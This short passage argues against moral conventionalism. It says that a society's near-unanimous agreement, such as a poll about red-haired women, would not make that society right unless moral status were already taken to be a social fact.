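Agreement wouldn't show that a society was right either, unless one already accepted that moral status is a social fact. Almost all of the reformer's neighbours could have given the same answer in a poll about red-haired women and still been wrong.
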